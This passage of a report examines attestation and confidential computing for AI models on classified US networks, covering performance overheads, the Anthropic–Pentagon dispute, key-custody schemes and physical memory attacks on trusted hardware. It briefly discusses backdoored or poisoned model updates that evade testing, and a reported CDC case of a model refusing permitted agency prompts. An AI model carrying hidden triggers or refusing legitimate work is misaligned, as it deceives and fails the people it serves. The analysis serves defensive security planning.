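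Most of the MiniMax figures come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. Asad and Grunseid repeated the 32-request test in two sessions of five runs for each mode and found losses of 2.8% and 3.6%. On four GPUs, the loss was 1.5% and throughput was 94% of the eight-GPU figure. At 32 requests, the loss fell from 14.4% when the model wrote 256 tokens to 1.1% when it wrote 2,048. Encrypted traffic between GPUs is heaviest while the model reads the prompt, so the resulting slowdown is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is longer.

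Protection slows training more than it slows the use of a finished model. Each training step took 11 to 13% longer in the standard 16-bit number format, and 24% longer for a model using a more compact 8-bit format. Protection did not raise power use, and it reserved 0.7 GB of memory on a GPU with 183 GB usable.

They did not measure start-up time, attestation time, or models spread over several servers. The last omission could matter for the largest models, because confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network card and sends the data through the CPUs.

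#### Other measurements from 2026

In NVIDIA's own test, on B300 GPUs running the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5, confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0 to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of requests. The company advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the fourteen settings tested lost 2% or less. The test used serving software modified for confidential mode.

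Without such modifications the losses are much larger. Yin and Wang found that confidential computing reduced B300 serving performance by between 1% and 28%. The smallest loss was on a lightly loaded server, and the largest was with Gemma-4-26B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Changing one setting to turn off overlap raised Qwen3.6-27B's throughput from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. They put the remaining loss from confidential computing at about 1%, because an unprotected server with the same setting was only slightly faster. An agency would compare 4,104 with the best unprotected result, 4,522, and find a loss of about 9%. Most of their figures come from single runs, so they are better evidence of large effects than of small differences.

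Verma and Drean (2026) report a similar range in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* Their company, Tinfoil, sells private AI services that run on this technology, which makes their high figures more credible. Confidential computing added about 1% to the time between tokens with well-adapted software on Blackwell. With unadapted software, it added about 30% on busy servers and more than 100% on lightly used ones. Training throughput fell by 18 to 32% across Blackwell and the older Hopper generation. They suggest allowing for 25 to 30% overhead when planning capacity for busy Blackwell servers.

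*An Empirical Study of LLM Serving in Confidential GPUs* (Park and Thans, 2026) also found that overhead depends heavily on the serving software. It measured overheads of 1 to 13% with vLLM and 3 to 66% with SGLang, the two most common open programs for serving models. When requests had to queue, the overhead in waiting time was often twice the overhead in throughput.

Low single-digit losses are therefore achievable on current hardware, but an agency may not get them. Some of the necessary changes had not reached the serving software's standard releases when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests. A classified system may run an older approved release, and somebody would have to approve the modified version. The public tests also used models with downloadable weights, so they do not show how a proprietary model with its own serving software would perform.

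#### Why small models and heavy transfers suffer most

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. In Yin and Wang's test, a large matrix multiplication reached 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown comes from communication with the CPU, which has to send the GPU instructions at each step.

Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra delay for each command. With vLLM, a model of nine billion parameters needed about 185 commands to produce each token for a batch of eight requests, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The unprotected step took 4.5 milliseconds, so the delay consumed about a third of the protected step. If a larger model needed the same number of commands but took 22 milliseconds per step, the same delay would cost only about 9%. For a fixed delay *d* and a normal step time *t*, the share of throughput lost is:

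o = d / (t + d)

Larger batches help too, because each step does more work. Software can also record a sequence of commands once and replay it with a single instruction. In a synthetic test, this cut the time penalty from 141% to 4%.

Bulk transfers are slower because all the data has to pass, encrypted, through memory that the CPU and GPU share. Yin and Wang measured a drop from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second on the B300. This hardly affects a model that stays in GPU memory, but some servers run short of GPU memory and keep part of the model, or saved results from earlier text, in the CPU's memory. Retrieving saved results increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Park and Thans found overheads above 150% when the server kept part of the model outside the GPU. Throughput can't fall by more than 100%, so this figure must be relative to the speed with protection on,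 which implies at least two and a half times as much hardware.

Start-up time matters too. Loading the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS in confidential mode took 287 seconds with standard software and 8.4 seconds with a loader that Yin and Wang adapted. An agency using the standard loader would wait nearly five minutes for each server to return after a failure.

#### The older Hopper results

Earlier measurements were mostly made on Hopper GPUs and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two small models on one H100 and reported throughput "drops" of 17.7% and 21.1%. They divided the lost throughput by the throughput with protection on, so their percentages show how much a fleet would have to grow to make up the loss. The actual losses were 15.0% and 17.5%. Schambach and colleagues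 found an overhead of 35 to 63% for an eight-billion-parameter model on an H200, and the smallest batch again had the highest overhead.

Newer hardware does not always reduce this overhead. Blackwell finishes the arithmetic sooner, so a fixed delay takes up more of each step. Yin and Wang saw the same workload lose about 10% on a slower Blackwell GPU and 26% on the B300. TDISP, a future standard for connecting devices directly to a confidential virtual machine, should remove much of the detour through shared memory, but it was not yet available on the tested systems.

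#### The cost in accelerators

Applied to a fleet of 1,000 accelerators, the formula gives very different answers depending on the software and workload.

| Measurement | Throughput lost | Accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 on B200s, modified software (Asad and Grunseid) | 3% | 1,031 |
| Qwen3.5-397B on B300s, worst setting (NVIDIA) | 7.5% | 1,082 |
| Gemma-4-26B on a B300, standard software (Yin and Wang) | 27.6% | 1,382 |
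| Qwen3-8B on a B200, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | 38.9% | 1,637 |
| Kimi K2.6 on B300s, one request at a time, standard software (Verma and Drean) | 48% | 1,924 |

The last row exaggerates the purchasing cost, because a server handling one request at a time has spare capacity. Its users would notice slower answers instead. A small classified network with few users could easily be in this position, and it would gain more from better software than from extra GPUs.

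### Attested boot without memory encryption

An agency can avoid almost all of this cost by requiring only attested boot, with the key service relying on a TPM quote. The model then runs in ordinary memory, with no encryption between the CPU and GPU to slow it down. In the formula, *o* is about zero, so the fleet stays the same size. Start-up still takes longer, particularly if the server also hashes a very large set of weights, and staff must spend time maintaining reference values.

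Attested boot also leaves the host's monitoring tools working, so it avoids the conflict with intrusion detection, though administrators could still read memory.

The objections about speed and reliability apply to both attested boot and full confidential computing, since either can block a server whose reference values are out of date, but the objections about throughput and lost visibility apply only to full confidential computing. An official who finds clearances and guards sufficient protection against administrators could therefore still require attested boot. A TPM quote does not automatically include GPU firmware, however, and the GPU reports in the tests above came from NVIDIA's confidential mode. Before relying on attested boot alone, an agency would need to confirm that its GPUs can produce a signed report in ordinary mode, or find another way to check them.

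## The case for attestation as a check between government and AI supplier

Attestation could also act as a check between the government and the company that made the model. The government depends on weights it did not train and cannot fully inspect, and the supplier may never see how the government uses its valuable product. In 2026, distrust between the two sides was the subject of two lawsuits and a presidential directive.

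### NSPM-11's clause on disabling or changing systems

In NSPM-11, the AI memorandum of 5 June, the White House directs national security agencies to ensure that neither companies nor adversaries can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on for their missions. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". The "other means" could include technical measures such as attestation, although *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, mentions only the contract clauses.

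The clause also contains the words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", but the grammar leaves it unclear whether they apply to the whole list or only to modification. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies prior approval to the whole list. A company that secretly switched off a model would break the rule on either reading. The readings differ for a supplier that openly holds some power over the system, such as control of a decryption key. An agency could perhaps approve that power on the fact sheet's reading, but no supplier may hold it if the words apply only to modification.

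The clause is about what a company is able to do, and a supplier may still be able to disable a model even if its contract forbids it. But the memorandum accepts contract clauses as a way to meet the requirement, so an agency could probably meet it with only a promise from the supplier.

The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including work those companies do as subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it in writing to two of the President's advisers within 30 days.

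### The dispute with Anthropic

#### The terms at issue

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. The most detailed public account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which sets out the facts that neither side disputed.

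The usage policy for the department's work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

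Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department by email that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI enables things that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said these views came from knowing how the models behave and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

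Secretary Hegseth met Anthropic on 24 February 2026. He called its concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

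#### The designation and the reasons for it

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He described the two restrictions as an attempt to gain an "operational veto". In a later declaration, he said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception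 to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

No one rebutted Anthropic's evidence about the technology. Once Anthropic has delivered a model for use on the department's systems, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the department's prompts. The weights do not change on their own. A new version has to replace the old one completely, after cloud providers and the department have tested it.

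The government's case then changed. On 17 March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but his declaration a week later dealt only with the risk from new versions. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They feared that the company might deliver a "poisoned" update. The change matters because attestation deals with the two threats very differently.

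#### The rulings and the position in December 2026

Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In California, Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also held that the company did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She reasoned that many IT vendors could slip an unwanted function into an update, and that the department had no specific basis for expecting Anthropic to do so. She added that the department could still choose another supplier.

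The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the department's decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the department considered authorized and necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

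Joel Thayer, who filed a brief on the government's side, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argued that the panel had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since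 2018. The designation under the 2018 act stands unless the full court or the Supreme Court intervenes.

The department has meanwhile moved most of its classified work to other suppliers. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters in September that Maven, a military system run by the software company Palantir, had switched months earlier. He also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of any dispute. Using several suppliers reduces the power of any one of them to hold up a mission, and it doesn't require attestation.

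### What suppliers agreed to

Some of the suppliers' terms became public in September 2026, when The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). The pages concern contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

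One of the contracts covers OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies, and many of the pages it had received were heavily redacted. The absence of a term on attestation or key custody from the public record is therefore weak evidence that a supplier never agreed to one.

In the most disputed passage, the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines a request. According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), the passage appears in an amended contract labelled P00003. A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted that amendment. OpenAI says that the passage came from an earlier draft, that it rejected the wording and that the final agreement omits it.

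The Pentagon also denies agreeing to the wording with OpenAI. A government lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later and said the department needed time to investigate. The lawsuit was for final documents only, and none of those released is marked as a draft. The records are good evidence that the department wanted a model that rarely refuses, but they do not establish whether OpenAI promised one.

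A supplier that promised a certain refusal rate could not use attestation to prove it had kept that promise, because refusal rates are measured by testing. Attestation could only show that the version on the server was the one that had passed the test.

### What attestation could give the government

If each server's evidence includes a hash of the model's weights, a verifier run by the government can compare it with the hash of the version the department tested. The department would then learn of a substituted model, or of altered serving software, before the model answered any questions. This would give the department a technical way to enforce the part of NSPM-11 on modification.

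The government has to control the list of approved values for attestation to work as a check on the supplier. A supplier that could update the list by itself could change the model and the list together, and every check would still pass.

On the undisputed facts, Anthropic could not have made such a substitution, because its role ended when it delivered the model. The cloud provider, the contractor whose platform hosted Claude and the department's own staff were better placed to do it. Attestation would have protected the department mainly against those parties, and against ordinary mistakes such as loading last year's version. It would do more to restrain a supplier that also operated the servers, as Google might, since it makes models and runs a cloud.

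Hashing the model's weights could also settle a factual disagreement in the case. Michael warned in his memorandum of "drift", in which Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, while Anthropic said that a deployed model cannot change by itself. If the weights have the same hash in June as they had in January, they have not changed.

A poisoned update is harder to deal with. If a supplier trained harmful behaviour into a model before delivery and the testers missed it, the department would approve the harmful version and record its hash, and every server running it would pass attestation. Attestation would still help once somebody found the problem, because the department could look up which servers had loaded that version, remove it from the approved list and return to an older one.

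Attestation does little to prevent a supplier from disabling a model. In Anthropic's case, the protection came from the company's lack of access. The department could get most of the security from reviewing the serving software for remote commands or an expiring licence, then use attestation to confirm that it was still running the reviewed software.

### What attestation could give the supplier

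Anthropic had almost no technical means of checking how the department used Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

Releasing the key only to approved machines would protect a supplier's weights from theft. It would also prevent a government office from moving the model to a system the contract did not cover.

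A supplier could also get evidence that agreed safeguards were in place. If a contract required software that filtered or logged certain requests, that software would be included in the measurement, and removing it would change the hash. The supplier's cleared employees could inspect the results on government premises. This would have been feasible for Anthropic, which had a Top Secret facility clearance. The department might still object, because the reports could reveal how many servers it was using and when.

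A disagreement between the two AI companies shows the limits of such evidence. In a leaked internal message, Amodei described the "safety layer" that OpenAI had reportedly agreed with the department as "safety theater". Attestation could answer a suspicion that the layer was missing by showing that it was installed. But it could not show that the layer stopped anything, so a critic who thought it ineffective would have no reason to change their mind.

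The evidence also covers only the server that produced it. A government that held an unrestricted copy of the weights could show the supplier a server with every safeguard in place and run the model on another without them. To rule this out, the supplier would need some control over the key.

### Who should hold the key

The two sides' interests conflict over who controls the key. If the supplier runs the service that releases the key, it can refuse to release it. As with a lapsed certificate, a model already running would normally continue, but the server could not reload it after a restart.

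Servers restart often enough to make this a serious power. Suppose an operator restarts each server once every 30 days to install security updates, and spreads the restarts evenly. If the supplier began refusing, a third of the servers would be out of use after ten days and all of them after 30. The operator could delay the restarts, but only by leaving known flaws unpatched.

Anthropic did not have this power over Claude. If the department had adopted attestation with a supplier-run key service, it would have let the supplier withhold a model, which is what Michael first warned about. The arrangement also seems incompatible with the stricter reading of NSPM-11.

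If the government holds every key instead, it can run the model on any server, remove the safeguards or train the model further, and the supplier has to rely on the contract again. Several arrangements fall between these extremes.

#### Split keys

In the simplest arrangement, each side holds one part of the key and the server needs both. This stops the government from running an unapproved version on its own, but it also lets the supplier block a restart.

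Adding a third party can remove that veto. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 hides the key *K* in a straight line:

share(x) = K + a·x (mod p)

Here *p* is a prime number, *a* is a random number that nobody keeps, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after dividing by *p*. The supplier gets share(1), the government share(2) and an independent custodian share(3). Any two shares determine the line and therefore the key, but a single share reveals nothing about the key.

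With K = 7, a = 5 and p = 11, the shares are 1, 6 and 0. The supplier and the government can recover the key as 2 × 1 − 6 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. If the supplier refuses, the government and the custodian can recover it as 3 × 6 − 2 × 0 = 18, which also equals 7 modulo 11. Real keys use far larger numbers. The parties should combine their shares only inside the attested environment, because anyone who sees the complete key can keep a copy.

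Choosing the custodian is difficult. If it is another company, the two companies together could prevent the government from using the model. If it is an ordinary government office, the government in effect holds two shares and does not need the supplier. An inspector general might be independent enough, though it would need staff available whenever a server had to restart.

#### Escrow

Under escrow, the supplier normally runs the key service, and a sealed copy of the key is kept on the classified network for emergencies. The contract sets out who may open the sealed copy and when, for example if the supplier refuses a valid request or goes out of business. Opening it leaves a record, so the supplier eventually finds out.

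This gives the supplier notice but no veto. It depends heavily on the conditions for opening the seal. If a single official can declare an emergency, escrow is effectively government custody with added procedure. If an outside arbitrator has to agree, the model may be unavailable until the arbitrator decides.

#### Government custody with a fixed rule

The government could also keep the keys on its own network but agree not to change the rule for releasing them without the supplier's agreement. A hardware security module would automatically give the key to any server that matched a list signed by both sides, and any change to the list would require both signatures. The government could then restart an approved version without asking the supplier, but could not use the module to start an unapproved one.

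Patching is the weak point because each security update needs a new entry on the list. A supplier could decline to sign it and wait until the old version was unsafe to run. The parties could limit the supplier's signature to the weights and the safeguards, leaving the operating system to the government, but the government might then be able to alter the operating system to bypass the safeguards.

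| Arrangement | Can the supplier alone block a restart? | Can the government run a version the supplier has not approved? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier holds the key | Yes | No |
| Split key, both parts needed | Yes | No |
| Split key, any two of three shares | No | Only with the custodian's help |
| Escrow | Until someone opens the escrow | Yes, after opening it |
| Government custody, jointly signed list | Not for approved versions | No |
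| Government-only custody | No | Yes |

Every "no" in the last column assumes that the government cannot extract the key or the decrypted weights from hardware it holds. Both sides would also have to trust the chip maker, whose keys certify the evidence.

Government-only custody fits NSPM-11 best and is the easiest to operate. The government could still share attestation results, giving the supplier some evidence about safeguards but no power to interfere. A supplier that saw a breach could complain, go to court or decline to provide the next model. This position is much weaker than holding a key but stronger than the one Anthropic had.

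The jointly signed list is fairer to the supplier, but the department seems unlikely to accept one that limits how it uses the AI. It rejected Anthropic's two restrictions even as written terms, and technical enforcement would make them harder to set aside. After the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that "military authority and operational control" belonged to the President and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. The department would be more likely to accept a list that covered only theft protection, or safeguards it wanted itself.

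### What a matching hash leaves unproved

A matching hash shows that two files are identical. If the department has tested one of them thoroughly, it can apply the results to the other. Anything the tests missed will be in both.

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a date. The weights contain it from the start, so the hash does not change when it activates. Testers may never try the trigger. Michael's memorandum raised this danger, which also applies to models from suppliers other than Anthropic. The government conceded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The department therefore needs ways to look for backdoors in every supplier's models, including those of suppliers it trusts.

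Attestation does not address the concern that a model can behave badly even without a backdoor. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The CDC could have used a hash to confirm that it had the commercial version, but somebody had to ask the model questions about the agency's work to find out that it would refuse them.

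A model's answers also depend on material outside its weights. The department can measure the standing instructions and any adapters, because they change rarely enough for someone to approve each version. It cannot do this with users' prompts or the documents a model retrieves to answer them, which may differ every time. If someone plants a false report in an intelligence database, an approved model may summarize it faithfully. For the same reason, a model's answers can get worse over several months while the hash of its weights stays the same.

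A hash also doesn't show whether a use is lawful. The same model on the same server could summarize intercepted messages between foreign officers or between Americans. Whether the second task is legal depends on who collected the messages, under what authority and for what purpose. Anthropic's other restriction would be just as hard to check, because the measurements would be the same whether a person reviewed the model's choice of target or a weapon acted on it automatically.

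NSPM-11 forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing it. An inspector holding them to this would need records of what users asked and what happened to the answers. Attestation could confirm that the approved logging program was in place when the server started, but somebody with the right clearance and enough independence would still have to read the logs.

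## Whether the hardware withstands physical attack

Current server chips do not reliably protect their secrets from someone who can open the server. Intel and AMD acknowledge this in technical documents, and since 2024 researchers have defeated the protection with equipment costing about $10 to $1,000.

The three sides disagree on this point because they worry about different people. Supporters of a requirement are mostly concerned with administrators who work through software, whom the chips are designed to keep out. Opponents rely on guards and locked rooms to stop the physical attacks that the chips do not. An AI company that wants hardware to protect its weights from the government is in the most difficult position, because the government controls the room where the chips are kept.

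### What the chip makers promise

In its white paper on TDX, Intel promises security from "most software-based attacks and many hardware-based attacks". Its engineering documents are more specific. In an April technical paper, Intel (2026) rates how well TDX and SGX protect memory from a physical attacker. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

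| What a physical attacker tries to do | Standard mode | Mode with cryptographic integrity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Read memory | Partial protection | Partial protection |
| Alter memory | No protection | Partial protection |
| Replay old memory contents | No protection | No protection |

Intel answers "yes" in every row for software attacks. The protection against physical attackers reading memory is only partial because it depends on the attacker seeing the encrypted data only once. An attacker who pulls the memory out of a server gets a single encrypted snapshot, which should be useless, but one who watches the memory while the server is running can learn much more.

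Intel accepted this weakness to make the technology practical for large servers. The original SGX used a tree of counters to detect altered or replayed memory. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, gave the largest protected area then available as 93.5 MB, which is too small for a large AI model. Each extra level of the tree would have multiplied that area by eight but added memory traffic. Intel removed the tree to reduce this traffic, as Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, which Intel first published in 2021.

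AMD says more bluntly, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), that "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, explains that a customer therefore trusts the cloud company to look after the hardware but not to operate the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. This division of trust works only if different people do the two jobs. A classified facility can separate them, for example by keeping server administrators out of the machine room.

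NVIDIA's protection covers more of the hardware around the chip. According to Gu and colleagues, it is designed to protect against an attacker who tampers with the connection between the CPU and GPU, loads different firmware or unplugs the GPU. It is not designed to protect against one who opens the chip package to probe the memory inside, where the weights are readable. Such an attack is difficult and could easily destroy the chip.

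Taken together, these documents contradict the description of hardware enclaves as tamper-proof against physical access, which RAND's guide repeated from one company.

### The published attacks

The four main attacks of 2024 and 2025 all exploit the memory modules, which plug into the motherboard outside the processor. Three of them use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

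| | BadRAM (2024) | Battering RAM (2025) | WireTap (2025) | TEE.fail (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR4 | Intel SGX, on DDR4 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on DDR5 |
| Physical access | Once, to a memory module | Interposer in the server | Interposer in the server | Interposer in the server |
| Equipment cost | About $10 | Under €50 | Up to about $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
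| What the attacker gained | A way around memory protection | Access to read and change protected memory | Cryptographic keys | An Intel key that certifies attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| Effect on attestation | Broken on SEV-SNP | SGX attestation keys at risk | SGX attestation keys at risk | Forged SGX and TDX reports |
| Chip makers' response | New check at start-up | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |

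#### Redirecting memory

The BadRAM and Battering RAM attacks make two addresses lead to the same place in memory (aliasing). An attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor does not guard. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, 2025) reports that, as a countermeasure, AMD added a check for aliases when the server starts, a check Intel already had.

Battering RAM gets past that check because its interposer behaves normally during start-up. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that it turns malicious later "with just a flip of a switch". KU Leuven, where some of them work, presented the attack as evidence that the fixes made after BadRAM had left the underlying hardware exposed. The researchers confirmed to SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can patch the flaw.

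Intel (2025) replied that it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, because it had never promised that its memory encryption would stop such attacks. Intel also disclosed that two Fortanix researchers had reported a potential attack of their own, using an interposer that can replay old data. Fortanix's chief executive, Kashyap, later made an unqualified claim about keeping operators out, but the researchers' finding may be an exception.

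#### Recognizing encrypted data

WireTap and TEE.fail leave the data alone and only watch it. They work because the memory encryption is deterministic:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If the key and address stay the same, the same data always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address. An observer sees only two ciphertexts, and anyone who works out what one of them means can read every later answer. Intel encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, so an observer can build a separate dictionary for each block. Both attacks recover secret keys this way, as Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges.

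Software can make this harder by mixing fresh random values into sensitive data every time it writes the data, which uses extra memory. Intel warns that adding randomness only once just makes the dictionary larger.

Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for watching a memory bus at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand parts and recovered the Intel key from a fully updated machine by watching a single signing operation. Besides physical access, they needed to modify the operating system to put the right data on the one memory channel their equipment could watch, because Intel servers spread protected memory over at least eight modules. A technician with physical access but no administrator rights would find the attack much harder.

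The results on AMD were narrower. AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it does not hide the signals on the wiring. Chuang and colleagues used those signals to recover signing keys from a standard encryption library inside a confidential virtual machine, but they do not report extracting AMD's attestation key. A timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk overstates the published AMD result by saying that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from both companies' systems.

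The same timeline lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted an AI model's weights by studying changes in encrypted memory. The threat to weights has therefore been demonstrated, not just inferred from attacks on keys.

#### Attacks from 2026

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs no physical access. The researchers ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. An attacker with that seed could presumably sign a report stating that the firmware was up to date when it was not. Milan is an older generation, but agencies often keep servers for years.

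*Hello Again* (November 2026) uses an interposer on a laptop's flash chip instead of its memory. The attack defeats the protection against restoring an older copy of saved security data, in order to guess a Windows PIN without running out of attempts. The researchers found weaknesses in how both Intel and AMD use these flash chips, and the flaw on AMD systems does not depend on any fault in the chip. They tested laptops, so the result does not transfer directly to AI servers. However, it suggests that an agency would still be exposed to physical attacks if it chose attested boot without memory encryption, because that option also relies on small components connected by exposed wiring.

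### How one stolen key affects other machines

A verifier trusts an Intel report because a chain of signatures connects it to Intel. TEE.fail extracts the key in that chain that certifies a machine's attestation keys. An attacker with this key can create and certify a new attestation key, then use it to sign a report containing any measurements. The computer that sends the report does not need a trusted execution environment, or even an Intel processor.

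An agency's key service might give a model's decryption key to any up-to-date TDX machine running the approved software. A thief who can forge attestation reports could send the service one containing the approved measurements and the thief's own public key. The service would find the signatures valid and encrypt the model's key with that public key, and the thief could then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer.

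The service cannot distinguish this report from one sent by an uncompromised server. Once the agency learns of the theft, it has reason to doubt every report it accepted under that policy, because it cannot tell which ones came from uncompromised servers.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar failure with GPUs. They combined a forged CPU report with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer, and the combination passed attestation while the AI workload ran unprotected. The attack did not require breaking the GPU because the CPU's evidence was only weakly linked to the GPU's, a problem Kostal and colleagues have been trying to fix in their draft standard.

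A report forged with a stolen key still carries the identity of the machine the key came from. If the service accepts only particular machines, the theft does not necessarily make the others untrustworthy, and revoking the stolen identity's certificate can block it.

An air gap also helps, because a forged report has no effect until it reaches the key service, and a thief on the internet cannot send one to a classified network. An insider could still send one by connecting an unapproved computer or by running software on a computer already on the network.

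### What the GPU study could establish

None of these attacks broke NVIDIA's hardware directly, but that is weak evidence of its strength because NVIDIA documents so little of the design. Besides the exposed command metadata, Gu and colleagues found several smaller leaks on the path between the CPU and GPU.

Large data transfers took noticeably longer than small ones, so someone controlling the host might be able to estimate a transfer's size from its duration. Some structures that queue commands for the GPU were unprotected in shared memory. An attacker might use them to redirect the GPU to malicious commands, though a signature check may prevent those commands from running. The signal confirming that the GPU has erased freed memory was also unprotected. An attacker who forged it could perhaps make the driver treat an unfinished erasure as complete, which would matter if two missions used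 the same GPU in turn.

The researchers also read all of the about 4.2 million register addresses that the host could reach on an H100. Registers are small storage locations that control the chip or report its status. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, which suggests that NVIDIA's firewall blocks most access. Another 1,042 returned some other value. NVIDIA has not documented what most of them do, so Gu and colleagues could not determine whether leaving them readable is a risk.

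The closed code for AI programs was a larger gap. The researchers could not determine which of two security processors produces the attestation report, because a talk on NVIDIA's design names one and the company's patents name the other. They tested one H100 at a time, with AMD host processors, and did not test the multi-GPU arrangement that large models usually need.

The study did not include physical attacks on the GPU. The GPU is probably harder to attack than the CPU because its memory is inside the chip package, where the cheap interposers cannot fit. But the virtual machine on the CPU configures the GPU and holds keys for the encrypted connection to it. Gu and colleagues point out that compromising that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. An attacker who recovered those keys from the CPU's memory could plausibly decrypt weights on their way to the GPU, although none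 of the four memory attacks was reported to have done this.

### In a guarded facility

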